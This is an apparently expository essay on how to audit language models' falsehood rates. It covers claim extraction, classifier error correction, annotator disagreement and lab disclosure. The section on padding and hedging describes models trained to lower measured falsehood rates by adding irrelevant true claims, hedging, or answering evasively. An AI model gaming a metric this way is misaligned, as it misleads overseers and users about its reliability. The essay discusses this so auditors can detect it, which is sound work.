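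| Model | Checkable sentences | True rate | Measured rate, $u$ = 40% | Measured rate, $u$ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4.0% | 8.0% | 3.6% |
| B | 80% | 5.0% | 6.1% | 4.8% |

With $u = 40\%$, the more truthful model gets the worse score. The order reverses once $u$ goes above about 16%. Low recall can also reverse the order. If B made most of its errors in mixed sentences that the classifier skipped, B could look better than A even with $u = 0$.

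In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024), Wanner, Ebner and colleagues found that the method of extracting claims changed which of two models ranked higher. They scored biographies by 12 language models, using seven methods of splitting sentences into claims. With FActScore's method, Wikipedia supported 55.9% of GPT-4's claims and 46.9% of those from Alpaca 65B, an older open model. With a method based on a grammatical parser, the figures were 35.6% and 36.5%, so Alpaca was slightly ahead.

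About 17% of the claims the parser produced from GPT-4's biographies didn't follow from the original sentence, compared with 6% for Alpaca. When Wanner and colleagues removed these claims, GPT-4 regained the lead, 43.8% to 39.4%. The bad claims probably don't explain all of that gain, since GPT-4 also gained six points under FActScore's method, where the filter removed fewer than 3% of its claims. The other six methods all ranked GPT-4 first among the 12 models, so only an unusually poor method changed which model came first. These errors also came from extracting claims from biographies, which contain few opinions.

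Rankings change more easily when models have similar scores. Amatya and colleagues compared a version of Llama 3.1 8B without factuality training to five versions trained to be more factual, and found few significant differences. Two of the five scored slightly below the version without this training when VeriScore checked biographies against web search results, but above it when the researchers used Wikipedia instead. When they ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers.

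How answers without claims are scored can greatly change a model's average. One trained version replied to most prompts in a single word, so VeriScore usually had nothing to extract. On general factual questions, Amatya and colleagues gave each answer without claims a score of zero, and the model's average share of supported claims was 10%. Leaving those answers out would have raised the average to 78%, probably enough to move the model from last place to first. They conclude that automatic scores of this kind shouldn't be used alone to certify a system's reliability.

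Errors at the verdict step can distort comparisons even when every method gets the same claims. In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested five automatic checkers that decide whether a document supports a statement. On one set of summaries, the checkers had similar accuracy, but GPT-4-turbo underestimated one system's error rate by 13 points, while two smaller checkers overestimated every system's error rate. Across eight datasets, GPT-4-turbo was wrong about 26% of the pairs of systems it compared, and the smaller Bespoke-7B was wrong about 20%.

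Godbole and Jia counted a checker as wrong about a pair of systems if it found a significant difference where human labels showed none, or missed one that the labels did show. When human labels clearly favoured one system, no checker significantly favoured the other. This suggests that automatic scores can identify large differences between systems more reliably than they can show whether a system's falsehood rate is under a fixed limit.

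## Designing an audit that measures and reports the disagreement

An auditor can't make careful readers agree about every sentence, but can find out how often they disagree and how much that changes the falsehood rate. The work goes in this order:

1. Fix the definition, the unit to count and the rule for claims that the evidence leaves unsettled. Publish all three before anyone has seen a result, since each can move the rate by several points.
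2. Pilot the guideline on answers from the audited model, revise it, and pilot it again on fresh answers. Pilots turn up cases that nobody thought of. For example, Metropolitansky and Larson point out that "The unemployment rate decreased in California" doesn't say when. So much ordinary text has the same gap that an auditor who dropped every such sentence would have little left to check.
3. Have at least three people label the main sample independently, including someone who helped write neither the guideline nor the classifier. They shouldn't discuss any sentence until all the labels are in.
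4. Keep every individual label, with the annotator's confidence, even after a discussion has settled on a final one.
5. Validate the classifier on the audited model's own answers, including the sentences it discards.
6. Correct the estimate for the classifier's errors.
7. Report a range that reflects both the disputed sentences and the sampling error.

### Sampling the discarded sentences

Suppose an auditor runs a classifier with Claimify's error rates on 10,000 sentences, of which 6,300 contain a checkable claim. The classifier keeps 6,349 sentences, including 433 without a checkable claim, and discards 3,651, including 384 with one. The auditor would not find those 384 by checking only the kept sentences.

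Two-phase sampling deals with this. In the first phase, the classifier sorts all 10,000 sentences. In the second, people take a random sample from each group and decide whether each sentence is checkable and, if so, whether it is false. The table shows typical results for 500 sentences from each group if 5% of the kept claims and 15% of the missed ones are false.

| Group | Sentences | Labelled | Checkable | False | Estimated checkable in group | Estimated false in group |
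|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6,349 | 500 | 466 | 23 | 5,917 | 292 |
| Discarded | 3,651 | 500 | 53 | 8 | 387 | 58 |
| Both | 10,000 | 1,000 | 519 | 31 | 6,304 | 350 |

The estimated falsehood rate is 350 out of 6,304, or 5.6%. The kept group alone would give 4.9%. Dividing the raw counts, 31 by 519, would give 6.0%, which is too high because the auditor oversampled the discarded group.

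From the sample, we estimate that 63% of sentences are checkable, with a margin of error of 1.7 percentage points. A simple random sample would need about 3,000 labels to match that margin. But the margin for the falsehood rate is about 2 points, slightly wider than 1,000 randomly chosen sentences would give, because half the labeled sentences came from a group with few false claims.

A very low limit requires many more labels from the discarded group. Seven false claims in that group would push the rate above 0.1%. To rule out that many with 95% confidence, people would have to check nearly 1,300 of the 3,651 discarded sentences and find none false.

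The sample within each group has to be random. Ni and colleagues built part of their training data by having people relabel only the 53% of sentences on which GPT-4's votes were split. That was a sensible way to save effort, but an auditor who did the same would not learn how often the unanimous votes were wrong.

### Correcting the share of checkable sentences

An auditor who already knows a classifier's error rates from an earlier test may want to reuse them. The Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists developed in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test, does this for the share of checkable sentences:

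$$\hat\theta = \frac{\hat p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat p$ is the share of sentences the classifier keeps, $q_1$ is its recall, and $q_0$ is the share of non-claims it correctly rejects. With Claimify's figures, $q_1$ is 0.939 and $q_0$ is 0.883. If the classifier keeps 63.5% of sentences, the estimated share of claims is (0.635 + 0.883 − 1)/0.822, or 63%. If it keeps half of another model's sentences, the estimate is 47%.

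The smaller the denominator, known as Youden's J, the more the correction magnifies errors. Claimify's J is 0.82. SAFE keeps almost everything, so its J is only 0.06, and an error of one percentage point in $\hat p$ would move the corrected share by about 17 points.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied this estimator to language models that judge other models' answers. They showed that it stays unbiased when the share of correct answers differs between the test data and the calibration data, which people have labelled. An auditor can therefore use calibration sentences with a different share of claims from the audited answers, as long as the classifier's recall and its rate of rejecting non-claims are the same on both.

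That condition can fail badly when an auditor moves from one model to another. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Mistral Large's J was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3. Using one model's calibration for both could lead an auditor to conclude confidently that the less accurate model was better. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model before sharing any calibration data, which requires some of the labels that sharing was meant to save.

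Even with accurate error rates for the classifier, the Rogan–Gladen estimator corrects only the denominator of the falsehood rate, which is the number of checkable sentences. It does not identify which checkable sentences the classifier missed or determine whether they are false.

### Correcting the falsehood rate

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) can correct the numerator. It starts with an automatic estimate for a large set of sentences, then adjusts it by the average difference between the human and automatic labels in a small random sample:

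$$\text{corrected share} = a_{\text{all}} + (h_{\text{sample}} - a_{\text{sample}})$$

In an audit, $a$ is the share of sentences that the automatic checker marks false, either in the whole set or in the sample, and $h$ is the share of the sample in which people find a false checkable claim. Suppose the checker judges all real claims correctly but marks 40% of non-claims false. It would mark 469 of the 6,349 kept sentences false, or 7.4%. In the labelled sample of 500, it would mark 37 false, while people found 23 false claims, a difference of 2.8 points. Subtracting this difference from 7.4% gives 4.6% of the kept sentences, or about 291 false claims. Adding the 58 from the discarded group gives a falsehood rate of 5.5%.

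That is almost the same as the estimate from people's labels alone, but its margin of error is 1.6 points instead of 2. The improvement is small because the checker raises so many false alarms. If it raised none, the margin would be about 0.6 points, nearly all of it from the discarded group.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, PPI gives more precise estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula when the labelled items are a random part of the data. A refinement, PPI++, gives the automatic labels less weight when they are poor. Auditors should therefore prefer PPI when they label a fresh random sample of the audited model's output, and use Rogan–Gladen only when the labelled items come from elsewhere.

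Most PPI methods also require the auditor to choose the sample without looking at earlier results, as *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes. Labelling extra sentences from answers already found to contain errors would break that rule. The margins above apply only to these 10,000 sentences. To generalise to the model's other answers, the auditor should resample whole answers when calculating the margin, since errors tend to cluster within an answer.

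Using human labels to correct an automatic judge doesn't always give a more precise estimate than using the labels directly. Lee and colleagues tested seven language models on predicting which of two chatbot answers people preferred. For all seven, using the same number of human labels directly would have been more precise. On an easier benchmark, correcting the judge was more precise.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of correction into a pass-or-fail certification test. The auditor assumes that the model's failure rate is at or above the limit unless the evidence shows otherwise. The test converts the limit into a threshold for the share of answers the judge marks as failures, then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

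Suppose the limit on false claims is 2%, and the automatic checker catches 90% of false claims but also flags 2% of true ones. It would flag about 3.8% of the claims from a model exactly at the limit. If people have labelled 1,000 claims to measure the checker's errors and the checker has judged another 10,000, the model passes when the checker flags less than 2.9% of those 10,000. A model that actually makes 1.1% false claims would have a roughly even chance of passing.

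With a limit of 0.1%, the threshold would be 1.3%, but the checker would flag 2% of the claims even if all of them were true. Giving a perfect model an even chance of passing would take about 68,000 human labels. People could certify the same limit by checking about 3,000 claims directly and finding no falsehoods, so an automatic checker doesn't help here unless its false alarms are extremely rare.

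### What the corrections can't do without an agreed label

All these methods treat the human label as the truth. Lee and colleagues state that they assume people either don't disagree or have a set procedure for resolving disagreements. If two annotators apply different definitions, Rogan–Gladen and PPI will give a different corrected rate for each annotator, and neither method can determine which is right.

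Dawid–Skene models, introduced in 1979, estimate the true labels from the labels given by several annotators. The procedure starts with a provisional label for each sentence, such as the majority's choice. It uses these labels to estimate how often each annotator misses checkable claims or marks other sentences as checkable. It then recalculates the probability that each sentence is checkable, giving more weight to the more reliable annotators, and repeats both calculations until the estimates stop changing.

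Estimating the share of checkable sentences and each annotator's two error rates requires at least three annotators. With two annotators and two labels, the model has five unknowns, but the data provide only three independent frequencies.

Dawid–Skene models are useful for spotting careless labelling. But if two annotators count forecasts as claims and a third doesn't, the model will probably estimate that the third often misses claims. Replacing one of the first two with someone who shares the third annotator's view may change the model's "true" labels, even though the sentences are the same.

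The models also assume that annotators make their mistakes independently. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) argues that language models used as judges may not meet this assumption, because they share training data and often belong to the same model family. Kohli (2026) measured the effect in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* by having nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The majority choice of 100 people was treated as the correct label.

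The nine models' errors overlapped so much that together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. Across four datasets, Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and independent-judge accuracy. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong on 9% of items. An auditor therefore can't replace human annotators with a panel of models and treat the models' agreement as evidence that a sentence is clear-cut.

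In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) argue that some items have more than one reasonable label, and that forcing raters to choose one hides this. They instead let raters select every answer they consider reasonable. When they compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments, the usual validation method picked a model that performed 34% worse than the one their method picked. They add that PPI estimates are also in doubt, because PPI relies on the same forced choices.

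An auditor could let annotators mark a sentence as "could reasonably be either". That would separate borderline sentences from those that one annotator mislabeled. The auditor would then correct the mistaken labels and include the borderline sentences in the reported range.

### Exclude, decide by majority or report both bounds

The strict rate excludes disputed sentences. It counts only claims that all the annotators agreed were checkable, so a developer can't easily dismiss an error as a matter of opinion. Excluding disputed sentences is a good way to choose examples for training a classifier, but in an audit it leaves out any falsehoods in those sentences and gives the developer a reason to make uncertain claims vaguer.

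A majority vote keeps more of the text and produces a single rate, which is convenient for a certificate. But it treats a sentence that two of three annotators accept the same as one that all three accept, and replacing one annotator could reverse the decision. Weighting each sentence by the share of annotators who accept it would make the rate less sensitive to one person's choice, but a single number still wouldn't show how much the rate depends on the disputed sentences.

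Reporting both bounds means giving the strict rate and the lenient rate, which also includes the disputed sentences. This takes more work because the verdict step has to cover those sentences too. The range may also be too wide to settle the question. In the previous section's example, the strict rate was 4% and the lenient rate was 7%. If those figures came from 1,000 randomly chosen sentences, sampling error would widen the range to between 2.4% and 8.9%. The model would then pass a 10% limit and fail a 2% limit, but the audit couldn't determine whether it met a 5% limit.

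An undecided result still helps the auditor decide what to do next. Labelling more sentences would reduce the sampling error, but only a clearer guideline would bring the strict and lenient rates closer together.

Someone who chose which disputed sentences to count after seeing the verdicts could get any rate from 3.4% to 8.2% in the same example, a wider range than the one between the strict and lenient rates. This is another reason to fix the rules in advance. The auditor must also fix the number of annotators, because each extra person is another chance for someone to accept a sentence that the rest reject.

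A certificate should report both bounds, along with the majority rate for readers who want one number. A model should pass only if the upper bound is under the limit.

### Whether to require a minimum alpha

A regulator might require annotators to reach a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80 before an audit counts. This simple rule would stop an auditor from using a guideline that annotators clearly don't understand. Krippendorff's cut-offs are well known, so the auditor couldn't choose a convenient one after seeing the results.

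However, alpha doesn't measure what matters most to the audit, which is how much the falsehood rate depends on the disputed sentences. The gap between the lenient and strict rates is

$$\text{gap} = \frac{D}{S+D}\,(d-s)$$

where $S$ is the number of sentences that all annotators accept, $D$ is the number of disputed ones, and $s$ and $d$ are the shares of each that are false. Alpha depends on how many disputed sentences there are, but not on how often they are false.

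In two hypothetical audits of 1,000 sentences, two annotators each call 63% of the sentences checkable, and 4% of the undisputed claims are false. If alpha is 0.80 and 20% of the disputed sentences are false, including those sentences raises the error rate by 2.2 percentage points. If alpha is 0.60 and 5% of the disputed sentences are false, including them raises it by about a quarter of a point. A rule requiring an alpha of 0.80 would accept the first audit and reject the second, although the second gives a much clearer estimate of the error rate.

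Auditors could also meet the requirement in ways that make the audit worse. Full Fact's narrower definition raised alpha from 0.53 to 0.70 by counting only claims about quantities. Dropping sentences that annotators feel unsure about or hiring people who have already worked together would also raise alpha. Alpha can also be low simply because nearly every sentence in the sample is checkable.

A better requirement would cap the gap itself, for instance at a quarter of the certified limit. Alpha would still be useful in the pilot. If it is low, the auditor should find out what people disagree about before labelling thousands of sentences. The final report should give alpha with a confidence interval, the percentage agreement and the share of each label.

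### Lowering the rate by padding or hedging

A developer can train a model to have a lower falsehood rate without making it more useful. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from training Llama 3.1 8B with VeriScore as part of the reward. Asked about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes, one early version said it had few details, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

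They compared several rewards across six benchmarks. The last column shows how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Unsupported claims per answer | Preferred to original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
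| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |

Rewarding detail as well as accuracy raised the share of supported claims by almost five percentage points, but the number of unsupported claims per answer also rose slightly. The model had added true general statements that had little to do with the question. The falsehood rate would therefore improve, even though the answers contained no fewer false claims and, as the fall in the last column shows, had become less helpful.

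To catch padding, an auditor needs to know how many claims are relevant as well as how many are supported, since the padded answers had the most supported claims of the four. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) proposes training models with a score based on the share of an answer's parts that are both correct and necessary, so irrelevant facts lower the score. But people may disagree about what is necessary at least as much as about what is checkable, so this score would need its own agreement figures.

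A model can also lower its falsehood rate by saying less. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained to avoid errors often learned to give very short or uninformative answers. Rewarding them for making more claims made the answers longer but produced the lowest accuracy on three benchmarks. Counting the correct, relevant claims in each answer would show whether a model had become evasive.

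Hedging is harder to detect. Suppose a model makes 100 claims that every annotator accepts as checkable, and 10 of them are false. Its developer then trains it to be vaguer when it is unsure, and 20 of the claims, including five of the false ones, become so vague that annotators disagree about whether they are checkable. The strict error rate, which covers only claims that every annotator accepts, falls from 10% to 6.3%. The lenient rate, which covers claims that any annotator accepts, stays at 10% if the checker still marks those five claims as false, so an auditor can detect the change from the gap between the two rates. If the 20 claims become so vague that every annotator rejects them, both rates fall to 6.3%, and the only sign of the change is that the number of checkable claims has dropped by a fifth.

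Reporting hedged claims (those with phrases like "I think") separately also shows whether they are false more often than the others, as they should be if the model hedges honestly. If both kinds are false equally often, users can't use the hedges to decide which claims to doubt.

Admitting uncertainty can be better than guessing, so a report should show how often a model says it is unsure. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a multilingual test of factual knowledge in which the model was wrong on 12.1% of questions and answered "Unsure" on 55.2%. If its other answers were all correct, it was wrong on about 27% of the questions it answered. A reader who saw only the 12.1% figure could not tell that the model had declined to answer more than half the questions.

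### What laboratories and benchmarks disclose

System cards rarely give enough detail for this kind of check. Even the GPT-5 card, which includes the claim-listing prompt, doesn't show how many claims the prompt missed or how many non-claims it listed.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 show why the procedure matters. In the original system card, OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking got 4.5% of its claims wrong on prompts representative of ordinary use. The news site Aigazine reports that the later GPT-5.2 card put GPT-5 Thinking at about 1.1%, also on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations. The prompts, the grader, the model version or the way of listing claims may have changed, and without knowing which, nobody can say how much of the difference comes from the selection step.

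The GPT-5.2 card also gives an error rate per response. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. Publishing both rates makes padding easier to spot, because adding true claims lowers the rate per claim without changing the rate per response.

Other announcements give only relative improvements. Claimer's *Public evidence library* lists OpenAI's claim that GPT-5.5 Instant produced 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims than GPT-5.3 Instant on difficult medical, legal and financial prompts. Readers can't tell from the percentage alone whether the number of false claims fell or the proportion of claims that were false. Shorter answers could account for some of a fall in the number, and padding answers with true claims could account for some of a fall in the proportion.

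OpenAI could report its factuality results in more detail, as it already does for other tests. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% confidence intervals for its tests of whether attackers can get round the model's refusals. OpenAI also warns in the card that safety scores from earlier cards generally aren't comparable, because graders and datasets change. But as Forlini reported, the card doesn't even give the number of test items for the hallucination benchmark.

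Academic benchmarks generally disclose more about claim selection. Metropolitansky and Larson published their guidelines, how well their annotators agreed (alpha), and the precision and recall of each method. They also reported the share of sentences Claimify dropped because it couldn't resolve an ambiguity, which ranged from 2.4% with DeepSeek-V3 to 5.4% with Mistral Large. An auditor needs that figure because it is larger than many of the falsehood rates laboratories now report.

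Many later studies reuse a published extraction method without checking it on their own models' answers. In the factuality-training study, Chen and colleagues reported accuracy, the number of supported claims and helpfulness, but didn't have people check the results because of the cost, estimated at $4 per answer. At that price, checking 250 answers would cost $1,000. Labelling sentences as checkable or not should cost less, because it doesn't require a search for evidence.

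Disclosure also has to cover changes made after publication. OpenAI briefly lowered its hallucination figures for GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, whose figure fell from 12.2% to 9.4%, then restored both. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, told Forlini that developers should say what changed in an assessment when they revise a score. The GPT-6 Astra card already has a dated change log, which records, for example, that OpenAI corrected its health results because of a misconfigured test. A falsehood rate needs a similar log of changes to the claim-listing prompt, the model that runs it and the rule for disputed sentences.
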